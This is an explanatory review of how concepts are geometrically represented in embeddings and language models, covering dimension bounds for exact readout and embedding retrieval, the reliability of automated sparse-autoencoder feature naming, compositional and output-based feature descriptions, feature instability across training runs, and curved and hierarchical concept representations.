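| | Small red | Large red | Small blue | Large blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Small | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ones | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rank of this table, which is the number of rows that remain after removing any that are weighted sums of the others, is 3. Quigley proves that the rank is the smallest number of dimensions that allows exact linear formulas for all the words (including one for "false" as well as "true"), and that affine formulas need one fewer. The extra row arises because "not red" is the row of ones minus the row for "red". Two dimensions are therefore enough to read out the four items exactly with affine formulas. For example, the items can be placed at (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so that the first coordinate is the answer for "red" and the second is the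 answer for "small".

Now suppose we also want a formula for "red and small". Its row is 1, 0, 0, 0, which is not a weighted sum of the other three, so the rank rises to 4 and affine readout needs three dimensions. It's easy to see why two are too few. The four points form a parallelogram, and for any affine formula f,

f(small red) + f(large blue) = f(large red) + f(small blue).

"Red and small" would need 1 + 0 on the left and 0 + 0 on the right.

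A program can still recover the combined meaning from two dimensions by reading "red" and "small" separately and multiplying the answers. Quigley proves that this works for any combination of "and", "or" and "not", as long as each basic word has an exact formula. The limit applies only to reading the combination in one linear step. The third dimension could store the product of the first two, much as the subspace method stores products of coordinates.

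Reading words separately can greatly reduce the number of dimensions needed. Ten independent yes-or-no properties produce 1,024 kinds of item, but ten dimensions are enough to read each property exactly with an affine formula. Having such a formula for every possible set of those 1,024 kinds would take 1,023 dimensions.

Relations can require more dimensions. Quigley reads a relation between two items by multiplying their coordinates in pairs and taking a weighted sum of the products. Reading "is identical to" without error by this method requires as many dimensions as there are items. The same is true of any strict ranking, such as "is larger than" among objects of different sizes.

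### Exact or merely separable?

A label often doesn't need to give an exact answer of 1 or 0, and it is enough for it to be separable. A label is separable if some weighted sum of the coordinates is above a threshold for every item the label applies to and below it for every other item. "Red and small" is separable in two dimensions because the coordinates add up to 2 for the small red object and to at most 1 for the rest. With a threshold, ranking by size needs only one dimension, since we can subtract one object's size from the other's and check the sign.

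Some combinations can't be represented even with a threshold. "Red or small, but not both" applies to the large red and small blue objects, so both would have to score above the threshold, and the small red and large blue objects below it. But the two pairs must have the same total score, because each pair includes both colors and both sizes. No single weighted sum of these two dimensions can therefore represent this description, with or without a threshold.

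Quigley tested both requirements on GloVe and word2vec, two older sets of word vectors with 300 dimensions. One list of descriptions came from properties that people had named for everyday concepts, and the other from categories in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy:

| | Properties, GloVe | Properties, word2vec | WordNet, GloVe | WordNet, word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 532 | 531 | 6,271 | 5,257 |
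| Descriptions | 76 | 76 | 171 | 143 |
| Rank | 77 | 77 | 166 | 139 |
| Median error of the best affine formula | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Descriptions that are separable | 76 | 76 | 159 | 136 |
| Separable with random vectors | 76 | 76 | 87 | 80 |

The error is 0 for an exact formula and 1 for a constant guess. All the ranks are well below 300, so there was room for exact formulas, but no description had one, and the lowest error was 0.25. Most descriptions were still separable. For the everyday properties this means little, because there were so few words that random vectors did equally well. On WordNet the word vectors clearly did better than random ones, though they failed on broad categories such as "action" and "activity". A description can be perfectly separable and still far from having an exact formula, as "urban area" was in both sets of vectors, with errors of 0.68 and 0.54.

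Quigley then trained new vectors with the correct answers as a target, and they allowed exact readout at every tested size that met the bound. Quigley also calculated how much of the original vectors' variance 300-dimensional vectors could keep if every description had to be exactly readable: 98% to 99% for the everyday properties and 80% to 83% for WordNet. A shortage of dimensions therefore can't explain why GloVe and word2vec have no exact formulas. Training used the answers for every word, so the experiment didn't test whether such formulas would also work for new words.

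### Which sets can a search return?

A composed query such as "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels" can pick out documents with little in common. A search engine that uses embeddings turns the query into a vector and returns the k documents whose vectors have the highest inner products with it. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked how many dimensions these vectors need so that every possible set of k documents is the answer to some query.

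They assume that all vectors have length 1 and that every document in the right set beats every other document by a score of at least 2γ. For n documents, the number of dimensions d must then satisfy

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. The proof is a packing argument. Two queries with different answers must disagree about at least two documents, by 2γ in each direction, and this forces the query vectors to be at least 2γ apart. We can therefore put a ball of radius γ around each query without any overlap. All the balls fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ, so their number can't exceed the ratio of the volumes, which is (1 + 1/γ) to the power d.

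With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical, the minimum numbers of dimensions are:

| Documents | Sets of 2 | Sets of 100 | Sets of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 12 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 10 billion | 19 | 809 | 7,137 |

Most web-scale systems use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research models about 4,096.

The margin matters a great deal here. Without it, four dimensions are enough to return every pair from any number of documents. Place the documents on the curve

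v(t) = (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t) / √2.

For documents at t = a and t = b, the function −(1 − cos(t − a))(1 − cos(t − b)) is 0 at both and negative everywhere else on the curve. Apart from an added constant, it equals √2 times the inner product of v(t) with a fixed vector. That vector, scaled to length 1, is a query that returns exactly those two documents. But with 100 evenly spaced documents, the smallest gap in score is about 0.0000013, and the rounding that large systems use to save space would erase that gap. The bound is therefore a limit on the reliable retrieval that people need.

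Weller and colleagues also looked for the best case by experiment, ignoring language and adjusting the document and query vectors directly until every pair was retrievable or training stalled. For 100 documents, this took more than 18 dimensions, although the bound is only 4. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimate that 512 dimensions stop being enough at about 500,000 documents and 4,096 at about 250 million. The four-dimensional curve already does better, so these estimates reflect what this kind of training finds and don't establish their claim that no real model could do better. The figures may still be a fair guide to what trained models achieve.

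To test real models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT, with documents such as "Jon likes Apples" and queries such as "who likes Apples?". The queries cover every combination of a small group of documents. They report that even state-of-the-art embedding models failed on it, despite the simple language. The cause isn't clear from this result, though, because a model can have enough dimensions for a task and still not have learned to use them, as Quigley's word vectors show.

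Short descriptions can pick out far fewer sets of documents than the bound covers. Weller and colleagues mention a collection of 325,000 documents with 20 correct answers per query, which has about 7 × 10⁹¹ possible sets of answers. A vocabulary of 10,000 words produces only 10²⁰ five-word descriptions, most of them nonsense. If each of these picked out a different set of 20 documents, the same packing argument would require at least 20 dimensions. The number actually needed could be several times higher, as it was in the experiment with 100 documents, but embeddings with hundreds of dimensions would still be enough.

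## Do the names given to learned features reflect the features' geometry?

Embeddings with hundreds of dimensions have room for a great many short descriptions, but the descriptions in use may not match the vectors. Sparse autoencoder features are a good test case because language models have already named millions of them. The usual method bases each name on the texts that activate the feature, without using the feature's direction.

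### From activating texts to a name

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe the procedure:

1. Run the model and its sparse autoencoder on a large sample of text (here 10 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words) and record where each feature is active.
2. Choose 40 short passages that activate the feature, and mark the tokens on which it is active.
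3. Ask a second language model, the explainer, what the marked tokens have in common.
4. Give the answer to a scorer, usually another language model, which uses it to predict where the feature is active in other passages.

For example, one feature was active in phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The explainer described the words that activated it as prepositions and verbs of movement or change, often indicating a return. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), AI agents repeat these steps, revising the description after each test.

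The last step has several versions. To compare them, Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well the descriptions of 81 features fitted particular passages, and correlated the ratings with each score:

| Score | What it tests | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Can the scorer tell whether the marked tokens are the active ones? | 0.69 |
| Simulation | Can the scorer predict how active the feature is at each token? | 0.60 |
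| Detection | Can the scorer tell which passages activate the feature? | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | Does the description make activating passages easier to predict? | 0.34 |
| Embedding | Is the description closer to activating passages than to others? | 0.32 |

The embedding score compares the description with the passages in the space of a separate embedding model, so it does not use the feature's own position.

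### How far to trust the scores

A feature's name depends on which passages the explainer is given. Paulo and colleagues found that names based only on the passages that activated a feature most strongly were specific but missed many weaker activations, while names based on the whole range of activations were sometimes too broad to be informative.

The first problem spoiled a small 2026 test of 40 features from the language model Gemma-3-27B. A language model named each feature from the five passages that activated it most, and the experimenter scored the name on the next ten. Detection and fuzzing scores were close to chance. The names were closer to activating passages than to non-activating ones by only about 0.01 to 0.02 in cosine similarity, and about 40% of the names were closer to the non-activating passages. Names based on another model's descriptions of the activations did no better.

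The experimenter later acknowledged that this split of the passages was inadequate. One feature's top three passages were about earning money on Redbubble, a print-on-demand site. The fourth came from a honey shop's help page, and the eighth was about an Indian bandit. No one could have predicted the eighth from a name based on the first few. The test is therefore weak evidence against names based on a broader sample, but it shows that the passages that activate a feature most strongly can have little in common with the others that activate it.

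The scores themselves are also unstable. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed parts of the procedure that should not matter and estimated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 would mean all of it, and they regard anything below 0.5 as poor. Each cell gives the results for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B:

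| Change | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random sample of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Different explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Paraphrased description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Fuzzing scores matched human judgments best in the earlier comparison, but here just changing the wording reordered the features. With a new sample of passages, the ten features that scored highest on simulation or detection overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance. The descriptions stayed similar even when their scores changed a lot.

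Zhang and Wang identify another weakness in scores based only on whether a feature is active. Suppose a feature responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, but its description mentions only Socrates. Both are so rare that a random sample of test passages may contain neither. A scorer that always answers "inactive" is then right every time, and the incomplete description gets a perfect score. Paulo and colleagues largely avoided this by testing with equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, but a yes-or-no answer still ignores how strongly the feature responds. Zhang and Wang instead have the scorer rank three passages by activation. On 80 artificial features, their method always rated the correct description above one that reversed high and middle activations, while yes-or-no scores did so for at most 22.

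### One feature at a time

The scores in the first table would not test geometry even if they were perfectly reliable, because each compares one name with one feature's activity. If someone replaced all the decoder vectors with random ones, the scores would stay the same, although the autoencoder could no longer reconstruct its inputs.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, offer a useful distinction from the philosophy of science. An explanation can predict each observation separately, and it can also predict how observations go together. They call the second quality co-explanation and define it as

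log P(all observations | explanation) − sum of log P(each observation | explanation).

Some researchers argue that research on the inner workings of neural networks often neglects the geometry of features. For example, naming scores don't measure whether two features' names correctly predict how the features are related.

Whether this matters depends on how closely a feature's activity is tied to its direction. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, measure how similarly two features behave by

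activity similarity = average of h₁h₂ / √(average of h₁² × average of h₂²),

where h₁ and h₂ are the features' weights on the same token. They prove that this similarity can be 0 when the cosine of the decoder vectors is 1, and 1 when the cosine is 0, even if the autoencoder reconstructs every activation perfectly.

A feature's name may not reflect its direction. Suppose a model uses a single direction for plural nouns, and one feature writes that direction in recipes while another writes it in contracts. The features might be named "ingredients" and "parties to an agreement", although their directions are identical. Now suppose the model adds two perpendicular vectors, p and q, whenever a text mentions a wedding. If one feature writes p and another writes q, both on exactly the same passages, the explainer would have no reason to name them differently.

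The wedding case is less likely in practice. Zhang and Wang explain that training tends to merge features that are always active together, because one feature that writes p + q gives the same result with fewer active features. Standard training does not directly penalise the recipe case, and they found an example in Pythia-160M. One feature was active on "the", and another on "whose" and the possessive ending "'s". Their decoder vectors had a cosine of 0.74, but both features were active at only 7 of the 366 positions where at least one was. Adding either direction to the model's activations changed its output in nearly the same way. Among many pairs of features with closely aligned decoder vectors, 21.5% consisted of features that were active in largely separate places.

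Most features with similar directions do seem to have similar activity. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared features between two small dictionaries for GPT-2. For pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, similarity in direction accounted for 87% of the variation in similarity of activity. Zhang and Wang instead compared features within one dictionary, where training discourages redundant features from being active together, which may explain why they found so many exceptions.

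### Comparing names with directions

Few studies have directly compared feature names with feature directions, but Zhang and Wang did. They had a language model name features from 136 sparse autoencoders, then turned each name into a vector with a sentence-embedding model. For pairs of features from the same autoencoder, they compared the cosine similarity between the two name vectors with that between the two decoder vectors. Over 95,206 pairs, the rank correlation was 0.42. It was positive in 130 of the 136 autoencoders, with a median of about 0.43, so a few unusual autoencoders can't explain the result.

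Names therefore reflect the geometry to some extent. If both similarities follow a normal distribution and we pick two pairs of features at random, a rank correlation of 0.42 means that the pair with the closer directions would also have the closer names about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is enough to help with browsing a dictionary, but far too little to locate a feature.

The result may also not hold for nearest neighbours. Zhang and Wang used about 700 pairs of features per autoencoder, while a dictionary of 4,096 features has 8.4 million pairs. A correlation over a sample like this could mostly reflect the difference between vaguely related features and unrelated ones. The sentence-embedding model adds uncertainty too, and a human reader's judgements of similarity might differ from both models' scores. In *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the overlap between two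 words' sets of active features closely followed the language model's own similarities, but not people's ratings of how typical the words were of a category.

Features with nearly identical names can also have very different directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) looked for features that detect words beginning with particular letters, such as "ab" or "ad". The median cosine between these features was 0.14 in a dictionary of 32,768 features for a Gemini model, and 0.008, almost exactly a right angle, in one of 131,072. The names "words beginning with 'ab'" and "words beginning with 'ad'" are equally similar in both dictionaries. Some of the features may have been poor detectors, since the researchers took the best one for each prefix without requiring a minimum accuracy. But a name alone can't determine a direction that changes with the size of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders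 Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that the features also depend on the training run.

Feature names may reflect other kinds of similarity better than they reflect geometry. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) started with a feature about weddings in a Gemma model and collected two groups of related features, one with similar effects and one with similar decoder vectors. The group with similar effects was more coherent. The researchers judged this by eye, so it is only suggestive, but it fits Suvorikova and colleagues' result that different measures of similarity can disagree.

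Names come closest to specifying a direction when they consist of a single word. A language model already has a vector for each word it reads, so the vector for "Monday" is the obvious candidate for the direction of a feature named "the word Monday". *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found an average cosine of 0.674 between the decoder vectors of single-token features and the input vectors of their tokens. For features that responded to several unrelated things, the average cosine with the most activating token was 0.392. At a cosine of 0.674, the best multiple of the word's vector accounts for about 45% of the squared length of the feature's direction (0.674²), compared with 15% at 0.392. The match weakened in later layers. It is also of limited help with composed descriptions, because phrases have no ready-made vectors.

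### Names built with AND, OR and NOT

A composed name with a fixed grammar would at least make names easier to compare. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, developed an early version for neurons, the individual coordinates of an activation. They used an image classifier and pictures in which people had marked every object, part and colour. A neuron's name was a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", and its score was

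IoU = (pixels where the neuron is active and the formula is true) / (pixels where at least one of these holds).

If a neuron is active on 100 pixels, a formula is true of 200, and 60 pixels belong to both sets, the score is 60/240, or 0.25. The search started with single concepts, added another concept to each, and kept the ten best formulas at every step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) later presented a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula.

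Letting descriptions combine up to ten concepts, instead of using only one, raised the average score from 0.059 to 0.099. One neuron's best single label was "bullring", which scored 0.05. A longer formula that included pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields scored 0.17. It corrected a misleading name, but still fitted the neuron loosely.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The words in a neuron's formula did not always show what the concepts had in common. One formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three contain vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label. Comparing only the words would put this neuron far from one named "fence".

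These formulas could not have matched the geometry of directions, because each neuron is a separate axis and any two neurons are at right angles, however many concepts their formulas share. In their experiments with text, Mu and Andreas let a formula include a word's five nearest neighbours, but those neighbours came from GloVe, a separate set of word vectors.

### Semantic regexes

Features of sparse autoencoders can lie at any angle, so a better grammar might help more there. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, designed one based on regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. It has three basic parts, or primitives:

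- `[:symbol color:]` matches exactly "color".
- `[:lexeme color:]` also matches other forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring".
- `[:field color:]` matches words for colours, such as "red" and "blue".

Modifiers restrict these parts or join them. For example, `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` matches "Green" in "Green Party" but not "green" in "green apple". Parts in a row must occur in that order, a vertical bar separates alternatives, and a question mark makes a part optional. The pattern `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` therefore matches "a red rose" and "a daisy".

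Boggust and colleagues compared these patterns with two ways of getting English descriptions from the same explainer model. They found the patterns about as accurate overall. With six measures and three dictionaries, there were 18 comparisons, and in five of them they could show statistically that the patterns were at most slightly worse than English. The patterns were also shorter and more consistent:

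| | Semantic regexes | English, from lists of tokens and their activations | English, from passages with marked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in characters | 41 | 55 | 139 |
| Identical descriptions from different samples of the same feature's passages | 33.6% | 12.2% | 0% |

Checking whether descriptions are identical favours short patterns over English descriptions, because two English sentences can mean the same thing without matching word for word. Exact matches are still useful for finding duplicate features. For example, two features in different layers of Gemma-2-2B both responded to "Advertisement". Their English descriptions were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", but both had the pattern `[:symbol Advertisement:]`.

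To test whether people understood the patterns, Boggust and colleagues gave 24 AI experts from their own institution descriptions of 12 features. The experts had to write three phrases that would activate each feature and one similar phrase that would not. On 9 of the 12 features, they did at least as well with the patterns as with the English descriptions. The English description of a feature for "expected to" also mentioned anticipation, so one participant thought the phrase would activate the feature only when someone was anticipating something. The pattern `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]` ruled out that interpretation. But `[:field days of the week:]` led many participants to write just "Monday", although the feature responded more strongly to days in full sentences. Because the researchers chose features for which both descriptions were accurate, the study compares how clear accurate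 descriptions are and does not show how often the explainer produces them.

A program can easily count the parts two patterns share, which would give a distance between names without a sentence-embedding model. But the weight of each part would have to come from the vectors, as with the size and colour words earlier. The same feature can also have several correct patterns. Boggust and colleagues tested each pattern against its own feature, so whether distances between patterns match distances between directions is still an open question.

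### Names based on what a feature does

Another option is to name a feature from its direction. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) used two methods to name a feature by its effect on the model's output. VocabProj rescales the feature's vector and takes its inner product with the vector of every output word. The explainer then bases the name on the 50 highest- and 50 lowest-scoring words. TokenChange raises the feature's activation while the model processes random texts, and the explainer bases the name on the words whose scores change most.

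In VocabProj, the list of words depends only on the feature's direction, so two features with the same decoder vector get the same list even if very different texts activate them. This would solve the recipe-and-contract case, although the explainer could still phrase the two names differently. The list may be a poor guide to features in early layers because it leaves out the later layers' computation.

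Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the names in two ways. To test whether a name described the inputs that activate a feature, they had a language model write some sentences that should activate the feature according to its name and some that should not, then checked which activated it more. To test whether the name described the feature's effect on outputs, they showed a judge three sets of text, one written with the named feature artificially strengthened and two with other features strengthened, and asked which set matched the name. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

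For one set of Gemma-2 features, names based on activating texts were right 49% of the time on the output test, compared with 57% for VocabProj and 55% for TokenChange. Names based on activating texts did better on the input test, scoring 86% for neurons in a Llama model, compared with 71% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. Combining all three sources generally gave the best results on both tests.

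In one of their examples, a feature was active mainly in passages about competition in business and finance, but strengthening it made the model write about war. Either description alone is misleading, but together they suggest trade wars and bidding wars. A two-part name also suits a feature with separate encoder and decoder vectors, since each part could be compared with one of the vectors.

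## Does a model contain a fixed set of things to name?

Every name in the previous section belonged to a neuron or to a feature of a particular sparse autoencoder. Researchers chose each autoencoder's size, how many features could be active at once, and its random starting values. A good set of names would be a lasting description of the model only if other choices led to the same features; otherwise, the names would partly describe the autoencoder.

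### The same data, different features

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared two autoencoders for one layer of Pythia-160M, each with a dictionary of 32,768 features. Both were trained on the same texts in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. An algorithm paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity between partners, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. The researchers counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this test, 42% of the features were shared. For dictionaries of 131,072 features for Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

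Adding runs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. It was also higher for an older design that penalises the total size of the weights instead of fixing the number of active features. Earlier studies of small dictionaries of that older kind had found more than 90% of features in both runs, so 42% and 30% are not fixed properties of these models.

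Many unshared features were easy to name. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on the detection test. The feature paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only about 0.10 and responded to fragments of words, often foreign ones. Shared features had better descriptions on average, but someone with only one dictionary can't tell which nameable features that dictionary lacks.

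### Splitting and merging

A larger dictionary may not solve this, because it can also change the features themselves. In one well-known example, a small dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A larger dictionary had three: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes plain text. This kind of splitting is fairly harmless for naming, because the old name is still correct and the new ones are more specific.

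A larger dictionary can merge features that a smaller one keeps separate. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features could have one for each colour and shape, and would use two of them to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine features could have one for each combination, and would use only one. Training rewards having few active features, so it favours the nine combinations, even though "blue" then has no feature of its own.

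Composed names handle this case well if additive composition holds. Suppose the colours and shapes have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and each combination's direction is the sum of its two parts, rescaled to length 1. "Blue square" and "blue circle" then have a cosine of 0.5, and "blue square" and "red circle" have a cosine of 0, so the cosine is exactly half the number of shared words. The phrase "blue square" also specifies the same direction whether the dictionary uses one feature for it or two, so the description can be more stable than the dictionary's features.

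Real features split into parts less cleanly. The researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 dictionary to approximate each feature's direction as a sum of about four parts. The parts of a feature for Albert Einstein included scientists, famous people, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. A language model that saw only the descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so a name composed from them would leave out nearly half of the geometry.

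Larger dictionaries also contain features that did not come from smaller ones. A dictionary of 1,536 features had 657, including one for "make sure", with no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. The researchers concluded that no single size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommended choosing the size to suit the task.

### A theory of atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proposes that a fixed list of features exists and that small dictionaries recover only part of it. The theory assumes that every representation is exactly a sum of at most K features from a list of M. If the inputs are varied enough, no other dictionary can describe all the representations exactly with fewer features per input. Any dictionary with fewer than M features needs at least twice as many for some inputs.

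The nine colour–shape combinations describe each object with one feature instead of two, but they aren't a counterexample to the theorem, because it requires the strengths of the features to vary freely. If both pale and deep blue squares occur, their mixtures of "blue" and "square" point in different directions, and no single "blue square" direction fits both. The theorem also requires every set of K features to occur together, including red with blue and no shape. Real concepts are seldom that independent, so the theorem gives conditions under which units would be unique but doesn't show that any model has such units.

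A second result is that, under similar conditions, dictionaries that are too small learn the most common atomic features, and larger ones keep those and add rarer ones. The paper compares this to inventing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree", but it would be awkward for describing a tree anywhere else, so two separate words are more useful.

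The researchers tested three predictions on two text-embedding models, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and the same cosine threshold of 0.7:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Features in small dictionaries reappear in all larger ones | 73% and 69% of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 did so |
| Dictionaries trained on different texts share features | 26% to 59% matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components, a standard statistical method |
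| Large dictionaries contain both broad and narrow features | For places, species and the first letters of words, detection at every level was best at one of the two largest sizes |

These results are compatible with the differences between random starts, because common features can be stable while most entries in a large dictionary are rare and depend on the run. Seventy percent of 4,096 features is about 2,900, or 2% of the largest dictionary. The theory also doesn't predict how many features should match, so both 26% and 59% count as support.

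In one test, a feature for words beginning with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, as if it had split, then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many features per text as the largest. Some splitting may therefore result from allowing too few features per text.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, questions the assumption that a direction stands for one concept. He trained a single vector that made a language model do four different tasks when he added it to the model's activations at four different strengths. He also found two vectors that each made the model do one task, but whose sum made it do an unrelated third. These experiments show that a name can be right for a direction at one strength and wrong at another, but they don't show that ordinary features behave this way, because Hewitt trained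 the vectors to do so.

### Curves

Some concepts vary continuously, so a list of separate directions doesn't suit them. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined such concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. The activations for days of the week formed a loop, and those for ages and temperatures formed curves. Those for colours formed a curved surface, with hue running around it. The paper also cites earlier work that found open-ended numbers, such as counts, along a curve whose ends don't meet. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved an activation from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

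For a simple version, place the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1. The distance between two days that are k steps apart is

d = 2 sin(180° × k/7),

which is 0.87 for one step, 1.56 for two and 1.95 for three. Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. Two perpendicular directions are enough to specify any point on the circle, but most points need both. With seven directions, one for each day, only one has to be active at a time. The preference for few active features therefore favours covering the curve with local features, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling.

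They trained five types of sparse autoencoder on one layer of the model and found this pattern, along with a lot of redundancy. Reconstructing each shape took many more features than the curve has dimensions. Different features responded to different days of the week. For years, some features responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

Even if each of these features had a clear and correct name, the names wouldn't show the curve. If the features for 1989 are "ends in 9" and "1980s", and those for 1990 are "ends in 0" and "1990s", two consecutive years have no label in common. But 1979 and 1989, ten years apart, share "ends in 9". People can work out the order because they know how years work, but a program that counts shared labels can't.

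A readable description of a point on a curve would instead give the quantity, its range and the point's position, such as "day of the week, Monday to Sunday and round again, Thursday". For the circle above, a program can use this description and the formula to calculate the distance from Thursday to any other day. To recover the vector, it also needs the centre of the circle and the vectors for two of the days. A less regular curve, such as one for temperature, needs more reference points because one degree may cover more distance on one part of the curve than on another.

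Curves may also explain some of the differences between training runs. Suppose weights can't be negative, as in most sparse autoencoders, and one run learns three directions 120° apart, which can reconstruct every point on the circle. Another run might learn the same directions rotated by 60°, which work equally well. Each direction in one run would then have a cosine of only 0.5 with its nearest match in the other, so the runs would share no features at a threshold of 0.7. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that having different sets of directions that work equally well causes some of the instability. This is a less natural explanation for the Supreme Court citation feature.

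### Groups of directions

To find a curve in an existing dictionary, someone has to work out which features belong together. Bhalla and colleagues model the probability of each pattern of active and inactive features as

P(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where sᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and −1 if not. The number hᵢ accounts for how often the feature is active in general. Jᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other features. The features for Monday and Thursday should exclude each other strongly, and that is as good a sign of a connection as being active together.

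In a test with three features each for days, colours and temperature, this method and a simpler measure of joint activity separated the groups most clearly, while the cosines of the decoder vectors did not separate them. The test covered only nine features, but it suggests that names might match the decoder cosines perfectly and still not show which features form a curve. Applied to a whole dictionary, the method found groups for temperature, colours, political bias and, unexpectedly, the imprecision of scientific measurements.

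*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) builds the groups of directions into the training. It limits or penalises the number of active groups and lets the weights within an active group vary freely. If a two-direction group represents the days, with Monday at (1, 0), then weights of (0.62, 0.78) have a length of 1 and an angle of 51°. The length shows that a day of the week is present, and the angle identifies it as Tuesday. Rotating the two directions leaves the group unchanged, so two runs that differ only by a rotation have the same groups to name, although matching their angles requires reference points.

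One test used artificial data made by adding up points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres. The groups recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. This test favoured the method because the data had exactly the structure that the method assumes. In DINOv3, an image model, the concepts typically had two to four dimensions.

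### Broader and narrower concepts

Splitting is less of a problem if a model represents both broad and narrow concepts, because "dog" and "labrador" can then both be correct names. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, describe an arrangement in which the step from a broader concept to a narrower one is at right angles to the broader concept's vector:

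(child − parent) · parent = 0.

For example:

| Concept | Vector |
|---|---|
| Animal | (2, 0, 0) |
| Mammal | (2, 1, 0) |
| Bird | (2, −1, 0) |
| Cat | (2, 1, 0.5) |
| Dog | (2, 1, −0.5) |

Moving to a more specific concept never changes the first coordinate, so "animal" applies equally to every concept below it. The vector for "cat" is the vector for "animal" plus the step from "animal" to "mammal" and the step from "mammal" to "cat". This resembles a dictionary definition, which gives a general kind and then the features that distinguish the thing from others of that kind. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the step from "bear" to "polar bear" might mean something like white fur.

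They also require the children of each concept to be equally far from one another. If the tree has L levels below the top and each concept has b children, the number of dimensions d must satisfy

d ≥ L + b − 1.

Each ancestor of a concept takes one dimension, and b equally spaced children take another b − 1. The example has two levels and two children per concept, so it needs three dimensions. WordNet's hierarchy has a depth of 14 and at most 25 children per concept, so it needs at least 38 dimensions, and CLIP's vectors have 768.

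The minimum is so low because different branches can reuse the same dimensions. If "sparrow" is at (2, −1, 0.5), the step from "bird" to "sparrow" is identical to the step from "mammal" to "cat". The positions are still distinct, but the same step now represents both distinctions. Giving every branching point its own perpendicular axis would take four dimensions in the example, and 16,384 for a full tree with two children per concept and 14 levels. That is far more than 768, although directions that are only nearly perpendicular would need fewer dimensions. A space can therefore hold a large hierarchy without a separately nameable direction for each distinction.

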